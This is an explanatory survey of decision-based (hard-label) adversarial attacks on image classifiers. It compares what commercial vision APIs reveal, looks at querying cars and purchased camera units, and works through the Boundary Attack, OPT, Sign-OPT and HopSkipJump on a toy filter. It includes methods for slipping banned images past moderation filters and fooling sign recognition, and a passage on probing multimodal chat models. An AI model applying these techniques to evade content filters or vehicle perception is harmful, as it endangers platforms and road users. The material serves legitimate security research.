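# Decision-based black-box attacks on commercial machine-learning services and intelligent vehicles

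## What is a decision-based attack, and why is it said to matter?

A decision-based attack, also called a hard-label attack, is a method of fooling a machine-learning system by sending it inputs and reading only its final answers. The attacker does not know how the model works internally and never sees the probabilities behind an answer.

*Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) uses the example of a social media site that runs every uploaded picture through a filter. The filter returns only "allowed" or "blocked". A user uploads a picture that breaks the site's rules, and when the filter blocks it, the user changes some pixels slightly and tries again. After many blocked attempts, a version gets through that still looks like the original picture to a human. The user never learns whether any of the blocked attempts came close to getting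 through.

### The basic terms

The version that got through is an *adversarial example*, which is an input altered, usually slightly, to make a model give a wrong answer. Each upload was a *query*, meaning one input submitted to the system together with the answer observed. The filter's model gave each possible class a numerical *score*, such as 0.93 for "forbidden" and 0.07 for "harmless". The site hid these scores and showed the user only the *decision*, or final answer. A decision can be one of thousands of object names, a match or mismatch from a face-recognition system, or a sentence transcribed by a speech recogniser.

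In *machine learning as a service* (MLaaS), a provider runs a model and customers use it over a network interface, usually for a fee per call. The social media filter is not quite MLaaS, since the uploader is not a customer of the model, but the two look alike from the outside.

A picture can be treated as a point in space. A grey picture with three pixels has three coordinates, one for the brightness of each pixel, and an ordinary photograph has many thousands. The model divides this space into regions, one for each answer, and the surface where the answer changes is the *decision boundary*. The blocked picture lies on one side, and the attacker wants a point on the other side that is as near to it as possible.

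"Near" needs a measure, and the usual ones are norms. For a change $d = (d_1, \dots, d_n)$ to the $n$ pixel values of a picture, the two that matter most here are

$$\|d\|_2 = \sqrt{d_1^2 + \dots + d_n^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|d\|_\infty = \max_i |d_i|.$$

The L2 norm is straight-line distance. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. Suppose the three-pixel picture has brightness values 100, 150 and 200, on a scale from 0 to 255. Adding (3, 0, −4) gives an L2 distance of 5 and an L-infinity distance of 4. Adding (4, 4, 4) instead gives an L2 distance of about 6.9, but the L-infinity distance is still 4. Adding (6, 0, 0) makes both distances 6.

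The *perturbation budget*, usually written ε, is the largest change to the input that the attacker allows, measured by a stated norm. The choice of norm determines which changes count as small. An L-infinity budget of 4 allows the change (4, 4, 4) but not (6, 0, 0), while an L2 budget of 6 allows (6, 0, 0) but not (4, 4, 4). *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, explains that attackers limit the change to avoid suspicion. Both norms only roughly approximate what a person would notice.

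Debenedetti and colleagues compared attacks on photographs by the number of queries they needed to reach an L2 distance of 10 or an L-infinity distance of 8/255, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A colour photograph 224 pixels square holds 150,528 values. Shifting every value by 8/255 produces an L2 distance of about 12, so the two thresholds allow a similar total amount of change but differ in how the attacker may spread it.

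### Four kinds of access

How an attacker searches for the boundary depends on what the system reveals. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, classifies attackers by how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing, and a gray-box attacker falls in between. The taxonomy divides query-based black-box attacks into those that use scores and those that use only labels, and it covers transfer from another model under a separate heading.

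That leaves four situations, which the table shows for the same small alteration to the blocked picture. The numbers are invented, and the alteration lowers the "forbidden" score from 0.93 to 0.90.

| Access | What the attacker observes |
|---|---|
| Full model (white-box) | Both scores, and how strongly each pixel pushes them up or down |
| Scores | 0.93, then 0.90 |
| Decisions only | "Blocked", then "blocked" |
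| No queries (transfer) | Nothing from the target; only the response of a substitute model |

An attacker who has the full model can compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which to move every pixel at once. In a *score-based attack*, the attacker estimates the gradient by making many small changes to the picture and noting how each one changes the score. In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the label, which stays the same until the picture crosses the boundary. The attacker therefore cannot tell that the alteration in the table was a step in the right direction.

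In a *transfer attack*, the attacker trains a substitute model, uses white-box methods to build adversarial examples against it, and only then applies them to the target. This works to the extent that inputs that fool one model also fool another. Vassilev and colleagues cite several studies that attribute this overlap to similar decision boundaries in separately trained models.

These categories overlap. Some attackers train their substitute model on answers collected from the target, so "no queries" describes only the pure form of a transfer attack. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) counts transfer as a type of decision-based attack, since it needs no scores from the target. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) keeps the two separate, as NIST does. This convention is more useful, and under it a decision-based attack is a *query* attack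 that uses only decisions. Suya and colleagues add a category between scores and decisions, for services that return scores for only the few most likely classes.

### The attacker's problem, stated formally

Write $f(x)$ for the label that the model gives to input $x$. The attacker's problem is then

$$\min_{d} \|d\|_p \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+d) \neq f(x),$$

where $p$ is 2 or infinity. In words: find the smallest change that alters the answer, seeing nothing but the labels that $f$ returns. This is the *untargeted* form, in which any wrong decision will do. In the *targeted* form the attacker picks a label $t$ in advance and needs $f(x+d) = t$. For a filter with two answers the forms coincide. For a road-sign classifier they do not, and turning a stop sign into one particular speed limit is a more demanding goal than turning it into anything else. (Strictly, an answer that changes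 is wrong only if the first answer was right, which is why researchers normally run these tests on inputs that the model already classifies correctly.)

Chen and colleagues express the difference between score-based and decision-based attacks with a function $S(x')$, which is the altered picture $x'$'s highest score for any other class minus its score for the original class. $S$ is negative while the attack is failing, zero on the decision boundary and positive once the attack has succeeded. In the filter example, $S$ starts at 0.07 − 0.93 = −0.86 and rises to 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80. A score-based attacker can see that rise, but a decision-based attacker can work out only the sign of $S$, which is negative both times. Chen and colleagues note that this makes the task harder than ordinary optimisation without gradients, where one can observe the function's value.

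Current papers state the same threat model with small variations. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes an untargeted attack on an online interface that returns only the top label. *GuidedRay* (2026) describes a targeted attack and replaces the goal of finding the smallest change with a fixed budget ε for the change and a limit of Q queries. It also assumes the attacker has at least one picture that the model already assigns to the target class.

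This last assumption is mild. Brendel and colleagues make a similar one, that the attacker knows at least one change, however large, that alters the answer. Replacing the forbidden picture with a photograph of a teapot would normally qualify. The hard part is making the change small, which their method, the Boundary Attack, does by starting from the altered input and working back towards the original.

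### Three reasons for taking these attacks seriously

When Brendel and colleagues wrote their paper, most attacks relied on gradients, scores or a substitute model. They gave three reasons why attacks that need none of these deserved their own category.

"Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks: Reliable Attacks Against Black-Box Machine Learning Models" argues that decision-based attacks matter partly because they are relevant to deployed systems, where an outsider can rarely get a model's scores and sees only its final decision. The paper gives face identification, autonomous cars and voice assistants such as Alexa as examples, but it does not survey products to support this claim. Its own commercial demonstration used two image models from the company Clarifai. These models did return confidence scores, but the researchers withheld them from the attack.

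Decision-based attacks are also said to matter because the attacker needs to know so little. A decision-based attack doesn't require knowledge of the target's architecture, or the substitute model and, usually, similar training data that a transfer attack needs. The argument leaves out that a decision-based attacker has to query the target repeatedly, while a pure transfer attacker doesn't have to query it at all before the final attempt.

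The remaining reason is that some defences may work less well against decision-based attacks. A designer can protect a model against gradient-based attacks by masking the gradient, that is, by changing the model so that its gradient becomes zero or useless near ordinary inputs. Adding randomness to the model's computation similarly hinders an attacker who estimates gradients from scores. But neither measure necessarily moves the decision boundary very far, and an attacker who reads only labels uses neither gradients nor scores, so these defences have less to disrupt. In their abstract, Brendel and colleagues write that decision-based attacks "are more robust to simple defences" than attacks based on gradients or scores, but in the body of the paper they write only that such attacks "have the potential" to be more robust. The claim is limited to simple defences, by which they meant gradient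 masking, built-in randomness and the robust training methods of the time.

### The same reasons in 2025

Yan and Yin (2025) repeat the argument in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, a survey of a decade of research. They write that in many real-world applications users can't see confidence scores, and that MLaaS systems provide a final decision instead. Decision-based attacks therefore apply to real systems such as intelligent vehicles, they argue, and require less knowledge than transfer attacks and are harder to defend against than score-based attacks.

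Yan and Yin's survey gives all three reasons but changes the wording. Its claim about deployed systems centres on MLaaS, where Brendel and colleagues referred more loosely to real-world applications. It also drops the qualifier "simple", which turns a claim about particular defences into one about defences in general. Yan and Yin cite no source for the passage. Elsewhere they acknowledge that an MLaaS system may return either a vector of confidences or a single category, and they use this difference to distinguish score-based from decision-based attacks. As for vehicles, their catalogue of digital attack methods includes ten decision-based ones and marks none of them as physical attacks, which are carried out on a real object in front of a camera.

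Chen and colleagues called access to decisions alone "the most practical threat model". *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) calls it the most realistic one, but adds that an attacker may need tens of thousands of very similar queries. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) describes it as "the most limited black-box threat model and hence the most practical".

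The "hence" in that last phrase combines two separate ideas. An attack that needs only labels can be used more widely, since it will also run against a service that returns scores if the attacker ignores them. But this does not show that deployed systems actually return only labels, which depends on the particular product.

### Two claims to keep apart

The first claim is that deployed systems reveal only decisions. For a commercial prediction service, one can check this by looking at what the interface returns. A vehicle has no such interface for strangers, so an outsider has to work from what the car displays or does, for instance through its *traffic sign recognition* (TSR), the function that detects and reads road signs from camera images. Debenedetti and colleagues mention another route, in which an attacker has physical access to a self-driving system whose model is protected by hardware.

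The second claim is that decision-based attacks are harder to defend against than score-based ones. Whether this is true can depend on what is held fixed in the comparison. The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of inputs for which an attack succeeds within its query limit and perturbation budget. A defence might cut a score-based attack's success rate from 95% to 40% and a decision-based attack's from 50% to 45% (invented figures). The decision-based attack then loses much less and ends up slightly ahead, but with a tighter query limit it could easily have ended up behind. The result also depends on the kind of defence. Blurring the scores targets attacks that use them, while *query monitoring*, also called stateful detection, can affect any attack that needs many queries, because the provider stores past queries and flags users whose queries are too similar to one another.

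Either claim could hold without the other. Even if most services returned scores, an attacker might still prefer to ignore them, and not only because of defences. Suya and colleagues ran targeted attacks with a limit of 100,000 queries against a model that returned its top label and the confidence score for that label. An existing attack that used only the label mostly outperformed a strong score-based attack that they had adapted to use the confidence score.

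## What do commercial services and vehicles reveal to an outsider?

Providers of image-recognition services publish technical references that list every field a call returns, so the claim that these services return only decisions is easy to check. The table below draws on Google Cloud's *AnnotateImageResponse*, for its Cloud Vision service; AWS's *ModerationLabel*, for content moderation in Amazon's image service, Rekognition; Clarifai's *Making Predictions*; and Microsoft's description of its current content filter.

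| Service and function | What comes back for each label or category | Kind of output |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision, labels and objects | A number from 0 to 1 | Score |
| Google Cloud Vision, SafeSearch (adult, violent and similar content) | One of five levels, from "very unlikely" to "very likely" | Coarse level |
| Amazon Rekognition, moderation | A number from 0 to 100; by default, only labels at 50 or above | Score, cut off |
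| Clarifai, image recognition | A probability for each listed concept | Score |
| Microsoft content filter | Safe, low, medium or high | Coarse level |

In this table, Google, Amazon and Clarifai all return numbers for at least one major function, and Microsoft's content filter grades content at four levels instead of only accepting or rejecting it. Yan and Yin's statement that MLaaS systems provide "a final decision, not uncertainty information" doesn't fit these examples. The type of output also depends on the function, even within one company. For a single face, Google returns a numeric confidence that it has found a face, but only a coarse level for whether the face looks joyful or angry.

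The scores can also have many decimal places. In a sample response from Clarifai, one picture gets 0.9343276 for "public", 0.9321725 for "tramway" and 0.9293912 for "business". An attacker who changes a few pixels could see the score for "tramway" change in the fifth decimal place, and score-based attacks rely on that kind of feedback.

### Two opposite accounts of the market

Both of the Clarifai models that Brendel and colleagues attacked returned confidence scores, although the researchers held that real applications rarely reveal them. One model recognised over 500 brands and the other over 10,000 celebrities. Each could return several names for a picture, with confidence scores for only those names. The researchers passed only the highest-scoring name, such as "Pepsi" or "Verizon", to their attack, which succeeded if the model then returned a different brand or person, or none. The experiment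 therefore shows that an attack can work on a commercial model without using scores, although the researchers needed them to pick out the top name.

Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2026) report nearly the opposite in *Adapting in the Dark*. They consider interfaces such as those of OpenAI, Clarifai and Google Cloud Vision, and state that most commercial ones return a probability distribution rather than a single hard label. They say this is because customers need to know how confident a prediction is, for example to set aside the doubtful ones.

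This is closer to the documentation, but it overstates what customers usually get, which is a partial list of separate scores. Zhang and colleagues use "distribution" to mean one probability for every class, all adding up to 1. The three Clarifai values above already add up to about 2.8, because a picture can be both "public" and "tramway", and the service leaves out the concepts it didn't find.

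Each account of what services reveal suits its writers' method. The attack by Brendel and colleagues needs only a label. Zhang and colleagues want to help a customer improve a rented model's accuracy on unfamiliar pictures. Their technique uses the model's entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which requires the probabilities $p_k$.

Their experiment also shows that outsiders can use the scores a commercial service returns. On a Clarifai model, they compared their technique with a standard one that uses repeated queries to estimate how to adjust the input. A score-based attacker does much the same, but here the goal was a more accurate answer. Their technique raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points for $0.40. The standard one needed over $100 for a similar gain, or more than 31,000 calls at Clarifai's price of $0.0032 per request.

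Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, who developed the decision-based attack RamBoAttack, name Google, Microsoft and IBM among a growing number of providers whose interfaces let an attacker exploit the hard label alone. This is true of any service that returns a label, whatever else it returns, so their statement does not imply that Google returns only the label.

### Cut-off scores and coarse levels

By default, Rekognition hides labels that score below 50, which hinders some attackers more than others. An attacker trying to get a violent picture past a filter built on the service starts with a high "violence" score, perhaps 96, and can watch it fall to 50. If the filter's own threshold is also 50, the attacker sees a score for the entire search. An attacker trying to make a harmless picture count as violent starts below 50 and sees no score for that label until the attack is nearly done. A customer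 who calls the service directly can lower the cut-off through a parameter and see those scores too.

According to Google Cloud (2016), SafeSearch computes a score between 0 and 1 for each category but gives the customer a coarse level instead. In the company's example, a photograph of avocado toast was rated "very unlikely" to contain adult, violent or spoof content but "unlikely" to contain medical content. Google attributed the higher medical rating to the photograph being a close-up.

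Suppose the four thresholds between the five levels are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 (invented values). If an alteration lowers the adult score from 0.93 to 0.90, the answer stays at "very likely", and the attacker learns as little as from a plain label. If the score drops to 0.79, the answer changes to "likely". A picture that must fall from "very likely" to "unlikely" crosses three boundaries. At each crossing, the attacker learns that the search is going the right way, whereas with a yes/no filter they would learn this only at the end. An attacker can also treat each boundary as a separate decision-based problem, so methods built for labels apply directly.

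Google Cloud now marks as obsolete a numeric confidence field that once accompanied the adult-content level in one of its client libraries, the code customers use to call the service. Microsoft's *Public Preview* announcement of its content-safety service gave the levels as 0, 2, 4 and 6, but these numbers give an attacker no more information than four verbal labels would.

### Chat models that accept pictures

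A multimodal chat model takes a picture and a question and replies in text. The reply "this is a stop sign" is a decision. To produce it, the model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Some interfaces let developers request these probabilities for some models, and others return only the text.

When token probabilities are available, their usefulness depends on how the question is worded. An open question spreads the probability over many phrasings of the same answer, while a question that allows only "yes" or "no" concentrates it on two tokens, so the probability of "yes" works much like a classifier's score.

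If a model picks its words at random in proportion to their probabilities, an attacker can estimate those probabilities even when the service withholds them. The attacker can get a rough score from 100 decisions by asking the same question 100 times and counting the answers. If "yes" has a true probability of 0.5, the share of "yes" answers will typically be within about five percentage points of that, since the standard error is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 100} = 0.05$. Asking the model how confident it is would give a poorer estimate, because the number it writes is just more generated text.

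### Where a decision is all that comes back

The applications that companies build on these services tend not to show the scores. Cloudinary, a company that stores and processes images for other websites, sells a moderation add-on that runs on Rekognition. The website's operator can set a confidence level for each category of content, with 0.5 as the default, and the add-on gives offending pictures the status "rejected". The operator can review rejected pictures and overrule the decision. Someone who uploads a picture deals only with the site, which doesn't have to tell them anything except that it won't publish the picture.

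A threshold can also turn coarse levels into decisions. By default, Microsoft filters content of medium severity or higher for the text models it hosts, so the user of a product with that setting learns only whether content was filtered. Google Cloud suggested a similar rule to its customers, in which people would check only the pictures that SafeSearch rated "possible" or above.

Debenedetti and colleagues give a phone's authentication mechanism as an example of a decision-only system that an attacker can physically hold. A phone that uses face recognition either unlocks or stays locked, and it typically demands a passcode after a few failures, so an attacker cannot search by making thousands of attempts on the locked phone itself.

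Hiding the score from users may protect a website less than it seems to. If an attacker knows or guesses which commercial service the site relies on, and that service sells scores to the public, they can open their own account there, use the scores to prepare a picture, and upload only the finished version to the site. The attack could still fail if the site shrinks or recompresses pictures before sending them on, uses its own thresholds, or runs a second filter.

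### Why providers withhold scores

Model copying is the security reason that Zhang and colleagues give. An outsider can send a service many pictures, collect the answers and train a copy on them. A bare label, "husky", teaches the copy one fact about a picture. A set of scores with 0.6 for husky, 0.3 for wolf and almost nothing for teapot also teaches it which classes resemble one another. Zhang and colleagues write that providers therefore often withhold the *logits*, the raw numbers $z_i$ that the model produces before it converts them into probabilities with the softmax function:

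$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Hiding the logits would conceal little if a service returned every probability at full precision. Since $\log p_i - \log p_j = z_i - z_j$, an outsider could recover every difference between logits and would miss only a constant that they all share. For example, logits of (2, 1, 0) and (12, 11, 10) both give probabilities of about (0.67, 0.24, 0.09). Several of the services in the table withhold more information by leaving classes out, rounding the numbers or replacing them with levels.

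Privacy is another reason. Models often give higher confidence scores to examples they were trained on, so an unusually high score can be a sign that a particular person's photograph was in the training data.

Google Cloud says it uses levels to give customers very stable results across model upgrades, a reason unrelated to attackers. If a new version moves a picture's hidden score from 0.83 to 0.87, the level stays the same and the customer's rule still works. Levels are also simpler to use, since a customer can follow a rule like "review everything rated possible or above" without knowing any statistics.

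However, the scores have commercial value. A site that wants stricter rules for nudity than for alcohol needs numbers, or at least levels, to set them. This helps explain why services sold to developers usually return more than a label, while products for the public usually don't.

### What counts as a query to a vehicle

Someone who rents a car can see which speed limit the dashboard displays, hear a warning, or feel the car brake or steer. None of these comes with a confidence score, so Brendel and colleagues reasonably treat autonomous cars as systems whose inner workings an outsider can't observe.

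The driver sees the output of a whole system, and the classifier is only one part of it. A camera takes many frames as the car approaches a sign. A detector has to find the sign in them, a classifier has to read it, and other software decides whether to display the result, perhaps after comparing several frames or consulting a map. If the dashboard stays blank, the attacker can't tell which of these steps failed.

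Section 1 wrote the answer to a query as $f(x)$, where the attacker chooses every pixel of $x$. On the road, the attacker chooses a physical object $o$, such as a sign with stickers on it, and the answer is closer to

$$y = g\big(C(o, e_1), C(o, e_2), \dots, C(o, e_T)\big).$$

Here $C$ is the camera, $e_t$ is the distance, angle, light and motion at frame $t$, and $g$ is everything that happens after the camera. The attacker controls $o$ but has little control over $e_t$, so the same sign may produce different answers on two drives.

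Variation between drives is a particular problem for decision-based attacks, which spend most of their queries close to the decision boundary, where small disturbances can change the answer. If each drive past a sign near the boundary had a 0.6 probability of giving the correct reading (an invented figure), taking the majority of five drives would raise that probability only to about 0.68. On a commercial service, one upload would usually be enough to determine the reading.

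Some of a car's behaviour also gives more detail than a decision does. A lane-keeping system may steer slightly more or slightly less, and the driver can measure where in the lane the car ends up. The distance at which a sign first appears on the dashboard also varies. If a set of stickers reduces that distance from 60 metres to 40, the attacker learns that the stickers help, even though the car still displays the right sign. These signals are noisy, but they can partly substitute for a score.

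### Testing a unit on a bench

An attacker can avoid much of the noise by buying the camera unit, running it on a workbench and showing it a series of images on a screen in front of the lens. With more skill, they might replace the camera's signal with exact pixel values and read the messages the unit sends to the car instead of watching a dashboard. The unit may refuse to work without signals from the rest of the vehicle, and its software may differ from the version in a given car. Owning the unit gives an attacker roughly the physical access that Debenedetti and colleagues had in mind. If hardware didn't protect the model, the owner could try to copy it out of the unit and would no longer need a black-box attack.

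An attack that works in the lab must also work outdoors. Yan and Yin divide a physical attack into three stages: designing the alteration digitally, making it into a physical object, and testing that object with a real sensor. Printers can't reproduce every colour, and cameras distort the image. Attackers usually compensate by designing for many scales and angles at once, which multiplies the queries. An attacker who checks each candidate under 50 simulated conditions needs 50 queries per candidate, while an attacker on a web service needs one. Yan and Yin also list 31 physical attacks on driving systems, 21 of them white-box and ten black-box, but the list doesn't distinguish black-box attacks that use scores from those that use only decisions.

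| | Commercial image service | Car on the road | Purchased unit on a bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the input | Every pixel of the file | The object, but not the light, angle or motion | The image on a screen, or possibly the camera signal |
| Same answer to the same input | Usually, while the model version stays the same | Uncertain | Usually, apart from camera noise |
| Cost of one query | A fraction of a cent | A drive past the object | Seconds, once the attacker has bought the unit |
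| Record of queries | The provider can log them by account | The manufacturer may collect some driving data | Only the attacker's own, if the unit is offline |
| Power to block the attacker | The provider can slow or close the account | Very little | None while the unit stays offline |

Querying a vehicle is much harder than querying a commercial service. At the price Zhang and colleagues paid, 10,000 queries to Clarifai cost $32. If each drive past a sign took one minute, 10,000 drives would take almost a week without a break.

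Whether a commercial service gives repeatable results depends partly on the provider. Clarifai advises customers to specify a model version in every call, because calls that don't specify one go to the newest version. The company offers version selection so that customers' products behave predictably, but it also lets an attacker keep querying the same model.

The provider's ability to block an attacker also depends on what the attacker sends. A paying customer who submits thousands of street photographs may look like any other customer. Debenedetti and colleagues assume that a site that filters uploads also logs queries and can throttle or disable accounts. They note that users can upload harmless pictures almost freely (Facebook lets people add 1,000 to an album at once), while a picture that the filter catches can lead to a suspension or a ban. An attacker can buy more accounts. A car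 maker cannot suspend someone who puts stickers on a sign, but it can change the car's software in later updates.

Much of the commercial market therefore shows outsiders more than decisions, since a direct customer often gets scores and otherwise may get levels. People who use an application built on one of these services do face the decision-only setting, because they can upload a picture but never see the service's reply. Vehicles also hide their scores, but a driver can't send the exact, repeatable inputs that a decision-based attack needs. Sending those requires taking the camera out of the car.

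## How does an attacker search with nothing but labels?

An invented filter makes it easier to compare the main ways of searching with labels alone. Its pictures have two pixels, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the changes that the attacker makes to their brightness. The filter blocks the altered picture as long as

$$0.6\,d_1 + 0.8\,d_2 < 5$$

and allows it otherwise. The original picture sits at (0, 0), the decision boundary is a straight line, and the nearest allowed point is (3, 4), at an L2 distance of 5. The vector $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ is the boundary's *normal*, meaning the direction at right angles to it. An attacker who knew the normal could go 5 units along it and be finished. In practice the attacker knows none of these numbers.

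### Why small changes give no information

A score-based attacker can find the normal with *finite differences*, changing one pixel at a time by a small amount $h$ and dividing the change in score by $h$. If the filter returned $0.6\,d_1 + 0.8\,d_2 - 5$ as its score, the original picture would score −5. Raising the first pixel by 0.1 would give −4.94, a slope of 0.6, and raising the second by 0.1 would give −4.92, a slope of 0.8. The attacker would have the exact normal after three queries.

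With labels, the same three queries all return "blocked", so both slopes come out as zero. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) illustrate this in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* by putting labels into the function that white-box attacks normally minimise. The smooth surface turns into flat steps, where no direction looks better than any other. A larger $h$ doesn't help much. The attacker would have to raise the first pixel by 8.33 before the label changed, and in a real photograph even the largest change to one pixel may not change the label.

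Attackers need more queries with labels than with scores, mainly because a small change to a picture usually leaves its label the same. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), a paper on defences against score-based attacks, puts the number at dozens of queries for the best score-based attacks and thousands for decision-based ones. A small change does alter the label if the picture is next to the boundary, so decision-based attackers do most of their searching there.

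### A random walk along the boundary

The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues begins with an input that already gets a wrong answer. For an untargeted attack, they give every pixel a random brightness between 0 and 255, and draw again if the model still returns the original label. For a targeted attack, they take any picture that the model assigns to the target class. The attacker then repeats these steps:

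1. Draw a random change, scale it to a small fraction of the current distance from the original, and adjust it so that this distance stays the same. This is a sideways step.
2. Query the result. If the original label has come back, discard the step and draw another.
3. If the label is still wrong, move a little towards the original and query again. Keep the new position if the label stays wrong.
4. Adjust the size of both kinds of step according to how often they succeed.

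On the two-pixel filter, an attacker might start at (10, 0), where the weighted sum is 6 and the filter allows the picture. A random sideways step along the circle of radius 10 could lead to (9.80, 1.99), which the filter also allows. Moving 10% of the way towards the original then gives (8.82, 1.79) and reduces the distance to the original from 10 to 9. The weighted sum there is 6.72, so the filter still allows the picture. If the random step had gone the other way, to (9.80, −1.99), the sum would have been 4.29, the filter would have blocked the picture, and the attacker would have had to go back to (10, 0) and try again.

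The attacker uses the success rate of the sideways steps to adjust their size. Over a very short distance, even a curved boundary is almost flat, so about half of the sideways steps should keep the wrong label. The attacker shortens the steps if far fewer do, and lengthens them if half or more do. The steps towards the original follow a similar rule.

These inward steps must shrink as the search goes on. When the attacker in the example is 5.1 units from the original, the filter allows only the part of the circle within about 11 degrees of the normal, and at a distance of 5, it allows a single point. The search has converged once the inward step is close to zero.

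The Boundary Attack works with almost any yes/no test, provided the attacker can find one input that passes. The test could be that the original label is missing from the top five, or that a speech recogniser gets enough words wrong. However, Chen and colleagues point out that the attack discards steps that bring back the original label, even though these also carry information about where the boundary is. This loss of information matters more for photographs than for the two-pixel filter, where a sideways step can go only two ways. In a space of 150,528 pixel values, very few random directions lead usefully towards the nearest boundary point.

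### Turning labels into distances

Cheng, Le and colleagues search for a good direction instead of a good picture. Their method, OPT, assigns a number to every direction $v$, namely the distance from the original $x$ to the nearest point along $v$ where the label changes:

$$g(v) = \min\left\{\lambda > 0 \,:\, f\!\left(x + \lambda \frac{v}{\|v\|}\right) \neq f(x)\right\}.$$

For the two-pixel filter, $g$ is 8.33 in the direction (1, 0), 6.25 in the direction (0, 1) and 5 along the normal. The attacker must find the direction with the smallest $g$. This is easier than searching with the label directly, because $g$ usually changes gradually as the direction turns, while the label changes abruptly.

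The attacker can measure $g$ by binary search. Suppose the attacker knows that, in the direction (1, 0), the filter blocks the picture at distance 0 and allows it at distance 10. A query at 5 returns "blocked", so the boundary lies between 5 and 10. A query at 7.5 also returns "blocked", and one at 8.75 returns "allowed", so the boundary lies between 7.5 and 8.75. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries give the distance to within 10/1024, or about 0.01.

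Binary search can miss the nearest crossing if the boundary curves back across the line. A filter might allow pictures between distances 6 and 7, block them from 7 to 9 and allow them again after that. For its first measurement, OPT therefore moves outwards from the original in small, equal steps until the label changes, then uses binary search within the last step. Later directions differ only slightly from earlier ones, so the attacker begins at the previous distance and moves in or out by 1% at a time until the boundary lies between two queries.

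Once $g$ is measurable, finite differences work again. The attacker turns the direction slightly by adding a small multiple $\beta$ of a random vector $u$, measures the new distance, and computes

$$\frac{g(v + \beta u) - g(v)}{\beta}\, u.$$

Cheng, Le and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.005 and average this over 20 random vectors. They then change $v$ in the opposite direction to the average, to reduce $g$. For the two-pixel filter with $v = (1, 0)$ and $u = (0, 1)$, the distance falls from 8.333 to 8.278, which gives a slope of about −11, so the attacker should turn towards the second pixel. But an error of 0.01 in one of the two distances would change the slope by 2, so each distance needs an accurate binary search, which takes tens of queries.

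OPT never uses the model's own gradient, so it also works on models that don't have one. Cheng, Le and colleagues used it against gradient-boosted decision trees, which classify an input by checking its values against a long series of thresholds. They also proved that if $g$ is smooth enough, the search converges to a direction where $g$ is nearly flat. That direction may be the best only among those nearby.

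#### Asking only whether the distance fell

A year later, *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) showed that the attacker can skip most of these binary searches. To test whether a new direction is better, the attacker moves along it by the distance to the boundary in the old direction and makes one query. The boundary is closer in the new direction if the label is wrong, and further away if the label is still the original one (assuming, again, that the line crosses the boundary only once).

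In the example, the attacker moves 8.33 units in the direction (1, 0.005). The weighted sum is about 5.03, so the filter allows the picture, which means the new direction is better. This takes one query instead of a binary search, but the attacker no longer learns how much better the direction is.

Sign-OPT repeats this for $Q$ random vectors and averages them:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q} \operatorname{sign}\big(g(v + \beta u_q) - g(v)\big)\, u_q.$$

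A vector that lengthens the distance counts positively, and one that shortens it counts negatively. The attacker moves $v$ opposite to $\hat{g}$ and uses further queries to choose how far to move and to measure the new distance. A typical value of $Q$ is 200.

Cheng, Singh and colleagues also tried a more elaborate way of combining the answers. Each answer restricts the gradient of $g$ to one side of a plane, so they looked for the shortest vector that satisfies all $Q$ restrictions by a margin. This performed about as well as the simple average.

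Sign-OPT also has a convergence proof, but it is of little use for photographs. With $n$ input values, $T$ steps and $Q$ random directions per step, the bound on the remaining slope has one part proportional to $\sqrt{n/T}$ and another proportional to $n/\sqrt{Q}$. More steps reduce only the first part. For a photograph with 150,528 values and $Q = 200$, the second part is over 10,000 before any constants. The evidence that the method works on photographs comes from experiments.

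### Estimating the boundary's normal

HopSkipJump, by Chen and colleagues, uses labels to estimate the normal directly. The attacker starts with a misclassified picture, as in the Boundary Attack, but for untargeted attacks gets it by mixing more and more random noise into the original until the label changes. Each round then has three stages.

First, the attacker moves the picture towards the original by binary search, until it sits just on the wrong-label side of the boundary. Call this point $x_t$, where $t$ is the number of the round. The attacker then adds $B$ small random changes to $x_t$, one at a time, and queries each result. These are the probes. Each probe direction $u_b$ gets a weight $\phi$ of +1 if the label is wrong (which is what the attacker wants) and −1 if the original label comes back. The weighted average is the estimate of the normal:

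$$\hat{w} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x_t + \delta u_b)\, u_b,$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the probes. Finally, the attacker takes a long step along $\hat{w}$, away from the boundary and into the wrong-label region. If the step overshoots into a region with the original label, the attacker halves it until the label is wrong. The next round starts from there with a new binary search.

#### A worked example

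An attacker can start from a point on the boundary of the two-pixel filter, where the true normal is (0.6, 0.8), and probe a small distance in both directions along each axis.

| Probe direction | Label | Weight | Weight × direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Allowed | +1 | (1, 0) |
| (−1, 0) | Blocked | −1 | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | Allowed | +1 | (0, 1) |
| (0, −1) | Blocked | −1 | (0, 1) |

The average of the last column is (0.5, 0.5), which becomes (0.71, 0.71) when scaled to length 1. The cosine of the angle between this estimate and the true normal is $0.6 \times 0.71 + 0.8 \times 0.71 \approx 0.99$, so the estimate is off by about 8 degrees. The Boundary Attack would have discarded the two "blocked" answers, but here they contributed as much as the two "allowed" ones.

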